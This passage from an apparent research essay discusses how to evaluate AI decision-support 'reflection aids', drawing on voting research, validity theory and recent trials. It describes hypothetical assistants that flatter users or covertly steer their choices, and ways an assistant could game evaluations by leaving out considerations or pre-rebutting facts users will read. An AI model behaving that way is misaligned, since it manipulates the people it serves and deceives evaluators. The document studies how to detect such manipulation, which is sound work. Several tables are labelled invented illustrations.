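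*Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making* (Lau and Redlawsk, 2001) describes the usual experiment. American adults answered questions about their political views, registered with a party and took part in a mock presidential primary. Labels such as "Walker's stand on defense spending" scrolled down a computer screen, six at a time. Participants could click on a label to read more, but the other labels kept scrolling while they read. *Toward a Procedurally Plausible Model of the Vote Choice* (Redlawsk and Lau, 2005) reports that the primary had six candidates, with 45 items of information about each, and lasted about 20 minutes, so nobody could read everything.

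After participants voted, the researchers gave them complete information about two of the candidates and asked whether they would stick with their vote. About two-thirds said they would.

The method's main attraction is that voters themselves decide whether they voted correctly. But people who have just made a choice tend to defend it, so the two-thirds figure may be too high. Some of those who switched may have liked both candidates about equally and might have switched without learning anything. Asking some participants again without giving them new information would show how often that happens.

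An evaluator could give users of a reflection aid a file of checked facts after their session and count how many change their minds. The careful helper's users should find few surprises in it. The steerer's users might also stick with their choices, though, because they have become attached to them. To detect this, the evaluator needs a randomly assigned group that reads the file without talking to an assistant. These figures are invented:

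| Group | Want to accept after the session | Want to accept after reading the file |
|---|---|---|
| File only | no session | 40% |
| Careful helper | 45% | 42% |
| Steerer | 90% | 85% |

Few users of either assistant changed their minds. But after reading the same facts, the steerer's users were still 45 points more likely to accept than people who had read only the file.

### Calculating the correct choice

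The first method takes a lot of laboratory time, so Lau and Redlawsk devised a second one. Researchers take the voter's own positions, add expert judgments of where the candidates stand, and calculate which candidate fits best. In the experiments, they compared all the candidates on the topics that the voter had looked up for at least one of them.

For the woman with the job offer, independent advisers could score how well each option serves the things she cares about, from −1 to +1:

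| Consideration | How much it matters to her (0–1) | Moving | Staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career | 0.8 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Money after rent | 0.4 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Time with her partner | 0.9 | −0.6 | +0.6 |

Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives 0.30 for moving and 0.38 for staying, so staying would be her correct choice. With equal weights, moving would win 0.7 to 0.4. Weights can therefore decide a close case, even though they barely mattered on average in the election surveys.

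Lau, Andersen and Redlawsk report in *An Exploration of Correct Voting in Recent U.S. Presidential Elections* (2008) that the two methods correlated at about 0.61 and agreed in just over 74% of cases. If each method counted two-thirds of votes as correct, chance would produce 56% agreement, so kappa would be only about 0.4. The agreement is some evidence that both methods measure something real, but these two reasonable substitutes for the same voter's values still disagreed about a quarter of the time.

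Researchers can also use the second method with ordinary election surveys. Lau and Redlawsk estimated that about 75% of voters chose correctly in the five American presidential elections from 1972 to 1988. Lau and colleagues extended the series to 2004 and found an average of 75.1%, ranging from under 51% in 1980 to just over 85% in 2004. They estimated the candidates' positions by averaging the perceptions of respondents who scored above the median on political knowledge, rather than using a panel of specialists.

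Strong supporters of a party were about 22 percentage points more likely to vote correctly than people without a party, other things being equal. Part of this gap comes from the measure itself, which includes party loyalty among a voter's preferences. A loyal voter who had never read about a candidate's policies could easily be counted as voting correctly.

The method may also favour people who consider very little. Redlawsk and Lau sorted participants by how much they looked up and how evenly they compared the candidates. Those who searched thoroughly and evenly were usually the least likely to vote correctly. Redlawsk and Lau suggest, plausibly, that too much information may overwhelm people. But the scoring could also contribute, because someone who looks up more topics needs a candidate who fits more of her positions.

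An assistant could exploit this by keeping the woman's list of considerations short. If it never brings up her partner and the evaluator leaves out that row, moving scores higher, 0.84 to −0.16. The evaluator should therefore draw up the list independently of what the assistant discussed.

### Simulating what informed people would want

Another approach is to estimate what people would prefer if they knew more by looking at similar people who do. The political scientist Larry Bartels applied this to voting in 1996, and Scott Althaus and Martin Gilens applied it to opinions about policy. The calculation has four steps:

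1. Record each person's preference, knowledge and relevant traits, such as age and income.
2. Estimate how preferences vary with knowledge among people with the same traits.
3. Predict what each person would prefer with the highest knowledge score.
4. Average the predictions.

Suppose 1,000 people have job offers in other cities, and "informed" means passing a test about rents and contracts. The percentages are the shares who want to accept:

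| Trait | Informed people | Uninformed people |
|---|---|---|
| Ill relative nearby | 100 people, 30% | 300 people, 50% |
| No ill relative | 300 people, 70% | 300 people, 60% |

In total, 570 people, or 57%, want to accept. To simulate an informed population, the researcher applies the 30% rate to all 400 people with an ill relative and the 70% rate to the other 600. That gives 120 + 420 = 540, or 54%. Comparing informed with uninformed people would suggest the opposite effect, because 60% of the informed want to accept and only 55% of the uninformed do. This happens because the informed people are less likely to have an ill relative.

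With many traits, researchers use an equation such as

P(accept) = F(b₀ + b₁k + b₂x + b₃kx)

where k is knowledge from 0 to 1, x is a trait and F turns the sum into a probability. The last term allows knowledge to affect people with different traits differently. After fitting the equation, the researchers set k to 1 for everybody. Using this kind of model, Bartels estimated that incumbent presidents did almost five percentage points better than they would have with fully informed voters.

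The main assumption is that informed and uninformed people with the same measured traits differ only in what they know. But people who check rents before deciding could also be more cautious, and cautious people might turn down distant jobs whatever the rent. Suppose caution explains most of the gap in acceptance between informed and uninformed people with an ill relative, so that learning the facts would lower acceptance among the 300 uninformed ones only from 50% to 45%. The informed total then becomes 585, or 58.5%, so information would raise acceptance instead of lowering it.

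Gilens also ran experiments that avoid this problem. He gave randomly chosen people a specific fact, such as how small a share of the American budget goes to foreign aid, and compared their opinions with those of people who had not received it. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but the experiments measure only the effects of the facts the researcher chose to provide.

We would learn little about the woman herself even from a perfect simulation. If 30% of informed people with an ill relative would accept and 70% would stay, she could be in either group. An assistant that pushed everyone in her position toward staying would match the majority's choice but fail the other 30%.

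### What rheumatologists could and couldn't certify

An evaluator might instead ask experts to judge each case. *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*, the feasibility study mentioned earlier, used ten real cases with identifying details removed. Three paediatric rheumatologists from two countries recommended a treatment for each patient and then rated the aid's response as unacceptable, acceptable or excellent.

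| What they rated | Acceptable or excellent | Agreement between raters | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 97% | 93% | 0.96 |
| Acknowledging the patient's preferences | 97% | 93% | 0.96 |
| Appropriateness of the treatment | 70% | 60% | 0.46 |
| Factual consistency | 60% | 33% | −0.19 |

Like kappa, Gwet's AC1 corrects agreement for chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The rheumatologists agreed closely on safety but not on whether the facts were right, where one might expect experts to be most useful. Some disputes were about how to read a patient's history. In three cases, for example, the aid recommended methotrexate alone, while the rheumatologists noted that it had worked earlier only in combination with other drugs.

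The rheumatologists agreed even less about what to prescribe. No two of them recommended the same combination of drug classes in more than one of the ten cases, and the aid matched each of them once. The researchers can't tell how much of this disagreement comes from different but reasonable treatments and how much from mistakes by the aid. They recommend that experts discuss cases together in future studies, which could correct misreadings. But doctors could also come to agree because one of them is senior or persuasive.

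The high score for acknowledging preferences doesn't show that the aid gave them the right weight. GPT-5 invented the preferences and the study coordinator reviewed them, so there was no real patient who could say whether the weight was right. A rheumatologist can confirm that the aid considered a patient's dislike of injections, and can say how well a tablet would work instead, but medical training doesn't teach how much extra pain that patient should accept to avoid a needle.

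A lawyer could check the woman's contract, and a doctor could explain how long her partner's father might manage alone. They could also point out options, such as a later starting date. If two career advisers then agreed on every fact but disagreed about whether she should go, using a third to break the tie would show only what most of the advisers value.

### A model trained to speak for one person

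A model of the woman might come closer to her priorities than a panel could. Sim, Foong and colleagues (*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, 2026) tested something similar for advance care planning, in which people set out the medical care they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Fifteen people aged 41 to 68 trained an agent built on GPT-4o. They told it which daily activities mattered to them, what they wanted from care, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life.

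Each participant then considered five scenarios, such as having incurable cancer or being bedbound after chemotherapy, and decided whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. They saw the agent's recommendation and reasoning only after deciding. They then said whether the recommendation matched what they would want, and the agent used their feedback in its next answer.

Sim and colleagues report that participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%). But in nine of those cases, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen, so it matched participants' own earlier choices in only 56 cases (74.7%). Participants and the agent each chose resuscitation roughly half the time, so chance would produce about 50% agreement, and kappa is about 0.5.

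In the nine reversals, people may have recognised something they had missed, or they may have yielded to a fluent explanation. One participant said, "I felt the bot was training me". Another found the agent too agreeable and wanted it to challenge him more. If a reflection aid influences the model in this way, an evaluator who then uses the model to judge the aid is relying on a standard that the aid helped to shape.

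An evaluator could avoid that by building the model before the session and keeping it away from the assistant. But the model would then penalise honest changes of mind, just as values recorded at baseline would. There is also no obvious way to validate it. Checking its predictions against the woman's choices assumes that those choices reflect her values, which is what the evaluator wanted the model to establish.

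The reasons people gave make the task even harder. One mother knew that resuscitation often fails but chose it in most of the scenarios because she wanted her children to know that everyone had tried. A model based only on her comfort and chances of survival could easily classify that choice as a mistake. Other people expected their priorities to change as their children grew up, so a model that was accurate this year might be wrong in ten years.

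### The fully informed self and its critics

Many of these methods are based on the idea that what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she knew more. In an influential 1986 version of this idea, the philosopher Peter Railton asked what a person would want her actual self to want if she were fully and vividly informed and made no errors in reasoning.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated, that milk will make him feel worse and that clear fluids would help. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids. That seems right, even though the actual Lonnie has no such desire.

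This question is about advice, and it can differ from the one the voters answered. A fully informed version of the woman would have no reason to read her contract, because she would already know what it said, but she would want the actual woman to read it. A test that measures only what people would choose after learning everything would miss that advice.

David Sobel argued in 1994 that there may be no coherent way for one person to become fully informed. To compare the two lives, the woman would need to know what each is like from the inside, which she can't learn from facts alone. Living both in turn wouldn't help, because ten years as a manager would change how a quieter life felt afterwards. She could perhaps forget the first life before starting the second and then remember both at once, but Sobel saw no good reason to trust her judgment after that experience.

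Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995. Appreciating some lives takes traits that would prevent a person from appreciating others, so fully informing the woman might require changing her personality. The resulting adviser could be so unlike her that she might reasonably ask why its opinion should count. Railton can reply that the adviser begins with her character and is concerned with her actual situation, but this helps only if the adviser keeps enough of her character.

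These objections don't undermine Lonnie's case, since he would accept that dehydration was relevant as soon as he heard about it. The same is true of the woman's rent. The objections are much more serious when she is deciding whether to become more ambitious or more settled, because the information could change the standard she uses to judge it. Her actual later self has also changed, but an evaluator can at least interview her.

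### Whoever chooses the facts

No evaluator can provide all the information, so somebody has to choose what goes in the file. Suppose 200 of the steerer's users want to accept their offers, and the evaluator randomly gives each of them one of two files, both accurate. One covers promotion rates, salary growth and the new city's parks. The other covers train times, the cost of caring for an elderly parent and how often newcomers feel lonely.

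Of 100 users, 95 still want to accept after reading the first file, and 70 after reading the second. A developer who used the first file could report, without lying, that 95% of its users had chosen correctly. Adding the second file to the first might not solve the problem, because users could stop reading before they reached the part about loneliness.

It would help if people with opposing views compiled the file before the trial and each user could ask for facts that neither side had included. The evaluator could also keep the two files separate for some users and report the 25-point gap. A large gap would mean the supposedly correct choice depended heavily on the selection of facts.

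The developer shouldn't see the files beforehand, because it could then train the assistant to rebut each item before the user reads it. The assistant might tell the woman that she will probably hear about lonely newcomers but that she makes friends easily. Whether or not that is true, she will already have a reason to ignore that page when she reaches it.

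## What the measures share, where they disagree and whether they can validate one another

An evaluator can't look up the woman's real values, but several imperfect measures might correct one another, depending on which faults each can detect. The table compares nine measures, assuming each is used as carefully as the earlier sections suggest. "Yes" means the measure would probably rank the careful helper above the assistant at the top of the column. The entries are judgments, because none of the studies compared all four assistants.

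| Measure | Sense of "better" | Main source of error | Flatterer | Steerer | Hobby chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed choice, with values asked beforehand | Informed, coherent | Honest changes of mind count as mismatches | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Decisional conflict | None clearly | Reassurance, premature closure | No | No | Partly |
| Regret | Good for her life | Outcome luck | No | No | No |
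| Stability and later endorsement | Coherent, partly her own | Memory, commitment | Partly | No | No |
| Same answer after rewording | Coherent | Slogans | Partly | No | Yes |
| Reasons in later unaided writing | Informed, her own | Rewards an approved style | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| A new decision made alone | Her own | Skills may not carry over | Yes | No | Partly |
| Wellbeing | Good for her life | Luck, adaptation | Partly | No | No |
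| Choice after reading checked facts | Informed | Selection of the facts | Partly | Yes | Yes |

Some of these entries are open to dispute. The informed choice measure detects the flatterer because its users fail the knowledge test, but it misses a steerer that teaches true facts and pushes people towards options that already matched their starting values. Decisional conflict scores might be better for the helper than for the hobby chat after a few weeks, once users have resolved their useful doubts, but not on the first evening. Regret gets three noes because an assistant can talk users out of it afterwards or favour conventional choices, and even aids that taught patients a lot barely changed it.

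The flatterer's users may change their minds when they start looking at flats, unless they have already resigned. The steerer's users can keep their new judgments for weeks, and people who spent the evening on pottery may simply keep the preference they arrived with. Rewording the question should still sway flattered users who have no slogan to repeat, but it should change few of the steered users' choices.

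A scorer would notice if a steerer's users gave reasons for only one side in their later writing, but a subtle steerer could also teach them a weak version of the other side. A woman whom the steerer pushed toward the job may still be perfectly able to choose an evening course, and one session with the helper may teach too little for its users to do better on that task than the hobby chat's users. The lift in wellbeing from flattery should fade once users stop talking to the flatterer, but a better decision may improve wellbeing too little to detect, and urging everybody to quit might improve it more. Checked facts should surprise the hobby chat's users more than the helper's. The flatterer's users may defend their choice despite the facts, and the steerer's influence can be detected only by comparing its users with people who read the facts without an assistant.

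No single measure distinguishes the helper from all three of the other assistants. The steerer is the hardest to detect, because nearly every measure depends on what the woman says or does after the assistant may already have influenced her. The measures also give conflicting results for the helper. When it mentions her partner's father, her decisional conflict gets worse but her reasons get better. An evaluator who expected good measures to improve or worsen together would conclude that one of the two was faulty.

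### Validating a measure without a right answer

Psychologists faced this problem with personality tests. An employer can check a test of manual skill against how well people later do the job, but no such standard exists for anxiety. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained how researchers could still investigate construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the quality it is named after. Researchers state a theory of how the quality relates to other things, which Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network. They then derive predictions from the theory and check whether the scores match.

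In one of their examples, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Anxiety becomes the better explanation if the test also correlates with how tense the students seem to their fraternity brothers and how poorly the students think after painful electric shocks, but hardly at all with their career aims or social class.

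The same reasoning applies to coaching pupils for a test. If coaching improves their schoolwork as well as their scores, the test is picking up a real improvement, but if it improves only the scores, the test is a poor measure of ability. Like the second kind of coaching, the flatterer improves its users' scores on the Decisional Conflict Scale without improving their thinking.

Cronbach and Meehl also offer the thermometer as a hopeful precedent. People first judged heat by touch, and they came to trust early thermometers partly because the readings agreed with touch. But different observers got the same reading from a thermometer, and the readings fitted regularities in how materials melt and gases expand. Scientists eventually trusted thermometers more than touch. A measure of preferences might likewise become more trusted than the crude signs first used to support it, but it would need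 to fit similar regularities, and research on reflection has found few.

Validation also requires agreement about the theory. If one researcher uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes suppressed hostility, they can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence about whether a test works. The steerer's users choose in line with the values they state afterwards. That would count in favour of a preference measure if "better" means "coherent", but not if it means "the user's own". The evaluator therefore has to specify what "better" means before collecting data.

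### Comparing traits and methods

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) pointed out that every score reflects both the trait a researcher wants to measure and the method used to measure it. To tell the two apart, researchers need to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations.

In this invented example, users of a reflection aid rate how clear they are about their values and how broadly they have thought. A week later, scorers judge both qualities from text the users wrote on their own. The figures in brackets show each measure's reliability, or how consistent its results are.

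| | Clarity, self-rated | Breadth, self-rated | Clarity, from writing | Breadth, from writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity, self-rated | (0.85) | | | |
| Breadth, self-rated | 0.62 | (0.80) | | |
| Clarity, from writing | 0.20 | 0.15 | (0.75) | |
| Breadth, from writing | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.35 | (0.78) |

Two methods of measuring the same trait should agree (convergent validity), and measures of different traits should agree less (discriminant validity). Here the two methods correlate at only 0.20 for clarity and 0.18 for breadth. Both are slightly higher than the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method, which are 0.15 and 0.10. But the two self-ratings correlate at 0.62, so people's ratings of their clarity are much more closely related to their ratings of their breadth than to how clearly they write. An evaluator who had only the questionnaire might have mistaken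 the 0.62 for evidence that the self-ratings were valid.

Real data can look worse. Campbell and Fiske reprint data from a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty. The two ratings correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Campbell and Fiske found such strong method effects throughout the literature. Researchers have since built elaborate statistical models for these matrices, but according to *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, the models often fail to reach a solution and researchers don't agree on how to specify them.

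### Two questionnaires and one mood

Mood could produce the high correlation between self-ratings. Suppose the woman rates her clarity and her satisfaction with the assistant, and that on standardised scales

clarity score = 0.7 × mood + other influences

satisfaction score = 0.7 × mood + other influences

If the other influences are unrelated, the two scores correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, even if neither depends on how carefully she thought. An assistant that lifts its users' mood by one standard deviation will also raise both scores by 0.7 standard deviations. Because the two measures correlate and improve together, the evaluator might take each as confirmation of the other. Mood may also partly explain why the job seekers reported feeling both consistent and satisfied in the same survey.

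Measuring mood separately would expose the problem, because the correlation would vanish among people in the same mood. If mood is not part of clarity, a correlation of 0.7 between mood and the clarity score would also mean, by Cronbach and Meehl's rule, that at least 49% of the score's reliable variation is irrelevant. But adjusting for mood could remove part of a real benefit if thinking clearly put the woman in a better mood.

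### One quality or several parts

Campbell and Fiske offer three explanations for why two measures of a trait might disagree. Both methods may be inadequate, one may measure something else, or the trait may not be a single thing.

Sweating and tense behaviour can both be used to measure anxiety, which plausibly causes both. Researchers call measures that share a cause in this way reflective, and such measures should correlate. Other measures are formative, which means they jointly make up the quality being measured. *Formative and Reflective Models* uses the example of socioeconomic status, which consists of education, occupation, income and neighbourhood. Finishing college raises a person's status even if her job, income and address stay the same. The parts needn't correlate, and a researcher who dropped income because it correlated weakly with education would be changing what "status" meant.

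Preference quality looks more like status than like anxiety, because a preference can be better in one of the four senses without being better in the others. Careful thought may well make people more informed, consistent, independent or eventually happier. But an assistant can supply facts, consistency or cheer without the user thinking carefully, so someone evaluating an assistant can't treat careful thought as the single quality underlying all four.

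A low correlation between measures of, for example, knowledge and wellbeing therefore doesn't discredit either measure. But two measures of the same part should agree. If a written test and an interview both covered the rent and the contract but gave very different results, at least one would be faulty.

*Reconsidering Formative Measurement* concludes that researchers should choose reflective measures over formative ones whenever they can. One concern is interpretational confounding, in which the meaning of a combined score depends on the other variables in the analysis. For example, if an evaluator chose weights that best predicted users' satisfaction, the total might mostly reward flattery. *Constructed Measures and Causal Inference* looks for a new model beyond both types, so the theory is unsettled. But the criticism applies mainly to combining the parts, and an evaluator can report them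 separately.

A total also hides trade-offs, as these invented scores show:

| | Informed | Coherent | Her own | Good for her life | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful helper | 75 | 60 | 80 | 55 | 67.5 |
| Steerer | 70 | 92 | 45 | 63 | 67.5 |

The helper and the steerer have the same average score. Counting coherence twice puts the steerer ahead, 72.4 to 66.0, while counting "her own" twice puts the helper ahead, 70.0 to 63.0. Because the ranking depends on the weights, a developer who chose them after seeing the results could decide which aid came out ahead.

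### How well researchers have checked the existing instruments

Trials of patient decision aids offer the longest record of such measures, but the validation is thin. *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* (Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 86 trials for measures of five features of a good decision process, such as feeling clear about one's values and discussing goals with a clinician. The trials used 17 instruments, but none covered all five features. Researchers had written 36 of the 59 knowledge tests for their own trials, and only 13 trials measured whether choices matched values.

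Even some of those 13 didn't check the match directly. They used versions of the informed choice measure that counted patients as successes if they knew enough, felt clear about their values and could say which option they wanted. Sepucha and colleagues warn that such results may only restate that aids improve knowledge and reduce decisional conflict. An aid that flattered users and gave them the relevant facts would score very well on these versions.

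*“It's valid and reliable” is not enough* (Sepucha, Matlock and colleagues, 2014) assessed what the same 86 trials had reported about the quality of their measures. *Are We Improving?* (Trenaman, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) did the same for 49 newer trials. Those trials contained 273 measures, 109 of which covered the main outcomes: the decision process, knowledge, and the match between values and choice.

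| Evidence reported for the main measures | 86 earlier trials | 49 newer trials |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 21% | 23% |
| Validity | 16% | 6% |

Only one of the 12 newer measures of the match between values and choice came with any evidence of validity. The measures may be better than this suggests, because the reviewers relied on what the trials reported and did not look up earlier publications. But they also accepted it as evidence when a trial report merely cited a paper and said that its scale was valid.

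Trenaman and colleagues add that validity is a property of the data from a particular use of a questionnaire and of the conclusions researchers draw from them, not a fixed property of the questionnaire itself. O'Connor's evidence for the Decisional Conflict Scale comes from people deciding about flu vaccines and breast screening, so it doesn't establish that the scale is valid for people who have just used a chatbot trained to please them.

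*Operationalising and Measuring Informed Choice in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 16 systematic reviews and found no consensus on what informed choice means or how to measure it. Many of the reviews were at high risk of bias. One review examined 16 instruments for informed consent. All 16 were internally consistent, but only one met the standard for divergent validity, which is how distinct a measure is from measures of other things. Internal consistency is weak evidence that a measure is valid, because people's answers can also fit together when every question picks up the same good mood.

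Instruments that assess shared decision making between patients and clinicians have similar problems. *The quality of instruments to assess the process of shared decision making* notes that a 2018 review found widespread deficiencies in them. These problems are not limited to medicine. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack argues that few psychologists test their measures as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, and that the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

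### When agreement counts as evidence

Using several methods to check one another is called triangulation. It works best when the methods have unrelated errors. Suppose a useless assistant has a 20% chance of appearing to help on any one measure. If the errors are independent, the chance that it appears to help on all three of three measures is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or less than 1%. If all three measures depend on the same mood, the chance is still close to 20%, and the evaluator will be much more confident than the evidence allows.

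Campbell and Fiske's data include a study of clinical psychologists in which staff and teammates rated each person, and each person rated themselves. For talkativeness, staff and teammate ratings correlated at 0.82, while self-ratings correlated with the other two at only 0.47 and 0.43. The 0.82 can't be treated as agreement between independent raters, because the staff could see the teammates' ratings before giving their own. But copying may not explain the whole difference, since staff and teammates both observed the person from outside, and their scores were averages over three judges.

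An assistant that steers users can undermine triangulation more thoroughly. If it persuades the woman that her career comes first, her stated values, choice, certainty, written reasons and later approval may all change together, and the five measures would then agree because the assistant had influenced them all. At least one measure should be something the assistant couldn't influence, such as values recorded before the session. Knowledge questions also help because an assistant can't change the terms of a contract, though it can choose which ones to mention.

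Predictions help most when they cover different kinds of evidence and the evaluator writes them down in advance. For the careful helper, an evaluator might predict that knowledge will rise at once, that certainty will fall at first and recover later, and that users will give more reasons against their own choice. A helper that only cheered people up would be unlikely to produce that whole pattern. If the evaluator explains the results only afterwards, almost any pattern will seem to fit. For example, the evaluator could take a fall in certainty as proof that people were thinking. Cronbach and Meehl therefore require researchers who revise a theory to test it on fresh data.

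### Testing the measures on aids built to be bad

Researchers can also check a measure by comparing groups that ought to differ on it, which is called known-groups validation. Thurstone and Chave tested a scale of attitudes toward the church by comparing churchgoers with people who didn't attend. Some overlap was expected because attendance isn't the same as attitude, but finding no difference would have counted heavily against the scale. In an example that Trenaman and colleagues reprint, 12 urology nurses averaged 14.8 out of 20 on a test of knowledge about enlarged prostates, and 167 patients averaged 5.6.

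Nobody can assemble a group of people known to have good preferences. But an evaluator can create groups that ought to differ by building a flatterer, a steerer and a hobby chat, then randomly assigning people to one of them or to the careful helper. Transcripts can confirm that each assistant behaved as intended. These results are invented:

| Measure | Helper | Flatterer | Steerer | Hobby chat |
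|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty that evening (0–100) | 58 | 77 | 80 | 61 |
| Correct answers about the offer | 78% | 52% | 75% | 51% |
| Reasons on both sides, a week later | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The helper ranks last on certainty, so an evaluator shouldn't use certainty as a sign of success, however well it correlates with other questionnaires. The knowledge test distinguishes the helper from the flatterer and the hobby chat, but barely from the steerer.

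Two steerers that push in opposite directions would give a sharper test. Suppose that afterwards 90% of one group want to move and only 10% of the other do. Random assignment made the groups alike, so roughly the same share of each, p, would be better off moving. At least |0.9 − p| of the first group and |p − 0.1| of the second must then have the wrong preference. These shares add up to at least 0.8, so averaged across the two groups, at least 40% of users are wrong. The minimum would be lower if some people would do equally well either way. A measure that still gives nearly everyone in both groups a high score can't be a good guide to whether their preferences improved. The evaluator can conclude this without knowing what any individual should do.

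A measure that detects obvious flattery may still miss subtle flattery. To check this, the evaluator could replace a quarter, then half, then all of the helper's questions with praise and see whether the score falls each time. Passing such tests would show only that the measure detects the faults the evaluator thought to include.

It would also be wrong to use a steerer on people with real job offers. The evaluator could use imaginary offers or small choices that people can reverse, and tell participants afterwards what the assistant was doing. That is enough to test measures of knowledge, certainty and reasoning. It would tell us little about measures of regret or wellbeing, because participants don't have to live with the results of an imaginary choice.

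## A trial that could show an AI reflection aid works

Suppose a developer believes its assistant behaves like the careful helper and wants to know whether it helps people with job offers. The trial should recruit people who have a real offer in another city, are still undecided, and have at least two weeks left to answer. Including people who had already decided would dilute any effect.

The evaluator first records everyone's values and current leaning, then randomly assigns each person to one of five groups:

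| Group | What people do | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Aid | Discuss their decision with the assistant | This is the version the developer wants to release |
| Questionnaire | Answer the same questions in writing | Shows what the AI adds to the questions |
| Hobby chat | Discuss a hobby with the same model for as long | Controls for attention, mood and time |
| Emphasis on going | Use a version of the aid that asks first and most about reasons to go | Tests for steering |
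| Emphasis on staying | Use a version that asks first and most about reasons to stay | Tests for steering |

A simpler trial would be cheaper but harder to interpret. *Putting AI into career coaching* (Ebner, Hofer and colleagues, 2026) compared a coaching chatbot with a waiting list among 82 people and found that the chatbot reduced negative feelings over three weeks. The benefit could have come from the chatbot, the coaching questions or having something to do, because people on the waiting list had none of these. Rahman and colleagues gave their comparison group a fixed text to read. This shows what conversation adds to reading, but a questionnaire would also make people work through the questions themselves.

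### What a questionnaire revealed about an AI career coach

The preprint *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) shows how much a questionnaire group can change a trial's conclusion. The researchers randomly assigned 517 employed adults, mostly in the UK and US, to three ways of setting career goals for the coming month. One group only typed in three goals. Another first answered written questions about their background, priorities and the activities that energised them. The third covered similar topics in a conversation of about 22 minutes with "Leon", a coach built on Claude Sonnet. Two weeks later, participants rated their progress.

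| | No support | Questionnaire | AI coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 105 | 111 | 107 |
| Felt guided through structured reflection (1–7) | 1.85 | 4.13 | 4.45 |
| Progress after two weeks (1–7) | 3.02 | 3.34 | 3.45 |
| How specific their goals were (0–4) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 2.04 |
| Goals unrelated to their careers | 13.2% | 10.6% | 40.3% |

Leon's users reported 0.33 standard deviations more progress than people without support. The questionnaire group showed about three-quarters of that gain, and the remaining difference of 0.08 standard deviations could easily be due to chance. The questionnaire's advantage over no support was not statistically significant either. Without the questionnaire group, the AI would have seemed responsible for the whole gain. Judging by the group sizes, though, the AI's effect compared with the questionnaire could be anywhere from about −0.19 to 0.35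 standard deviations, so the trial doesn't rule out a benefit from the conversation.

The satisfaction results were different. Right after the session, Leon's users were more willing to recommend the system than questionnaire users (by 0.52 standard deviations) or people without support (by 0.86). After two weeks, only the advantage over no support was still statistically significant.

Schimpf and colleagues also tested two explanations, including accountability, with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate factor. Leon's users felt 0.51 points more accountable than questionnaire users on a seven-point scale, and each extra point of accountability was associated with about 0.3 points more progress. Multiplying these gives an indirect effect of about 0.15 points (interval 0.04 to 0.31). But the researchers did not randomly assign people to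 feel accountable, and conscientious people may both feel more accountable and make more progress.

The other explanation was self-concordance, which means pursuing a goal because you enjoy or value it rather than from guilt or outside pressure. It is the trial's closest measure of whether a goal is someone's own, and it did not differ between the groups. Progress is also a poor main outcome for a reflection aid, because the woman could make good progress toward a move that doesn't suit her.

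The trial's questionnaire group could not continue until 20 minutes had passed, and 53 of the 84 people who abandoned the first session were in that group. Those who stayed may have been unusually patient, which weakens the comparison. A new trial should let people finish when they like and record how long they take.

### Two versions with opposite emphasis

The two emphasis groups test for steering without anyone having to know who should move. Both versions of the aid use the same facts, ask every question on the same list and recommend nothing. They differ only in which side they ask about first and how many follow-up questions they ask about it. These are invented results for two different aids:

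| Version | First aid: want to accept | Second aid: want to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on going | 62% | 52% |
| Neutral | 55% | 49% |
| Emphasis on staying | 41% | 48% |

If users' final preferences follow the aid's emphasis, the aid is steering them. With the first aid, at least 21 people in every 100 would have given a different answer after using the version with the opposite emphasis. With the second, the gap between versions is only four points.

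The reasoning comes from work on participants who try to please researchers. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) pushed participants in opposite directions in 11 standard tasks. For example, they told some participants that they expected them to give away more money than usual, and told others that they expected less. If people tend to go along with such hints, and any hidden pressure in the original task is weaker than the hints, the answer people would give without pressure lies between the two results. These hints changed behaviour by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. Telling participants that they would be doing the researchers a favour changed it by an average of about 0.6.

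By the same reasoning, the share of people who would want to accept without any slant is between 41% and 62% for the first aid and between 48% and 52% for the second. This assumes that the neutral version is less slanted than the deliberately slanted ones, which isn't always true. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Americans discussed politics with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Participants' opinions and budget choices tended to follow the model's bias, even when it conflicted with their own party's views. But on little-known policies that liberals tend to support, the neutral version moved people in both parties to the left, and the liberal version moved them no further.

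As with reworded questions, opposite reactions could cancel out. For example, an assistant that kept returning to people's salary might irritate some of them into deciding to stay. The evaluator should therefore check whether more people changed their minds in the emphasis groups than in the neutral one. Question order could also matter on paper. By giving half the questionnaire group each order, the evaluator could roughly estimate how much of the gap comes from the order and how much from the conversation.

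### Protecting people with real offers

Even mild emphasis could affect the life of someone with a real job offer, so the evaluator should first test the two versions on invented offers. If the results differ a lot, the developer has to fix the aid, but the experiment won't have led anyone to quit a job. If they differ only a little, a test with real offers is easier to justify, although people may think less carefully about invented offers than real ones.

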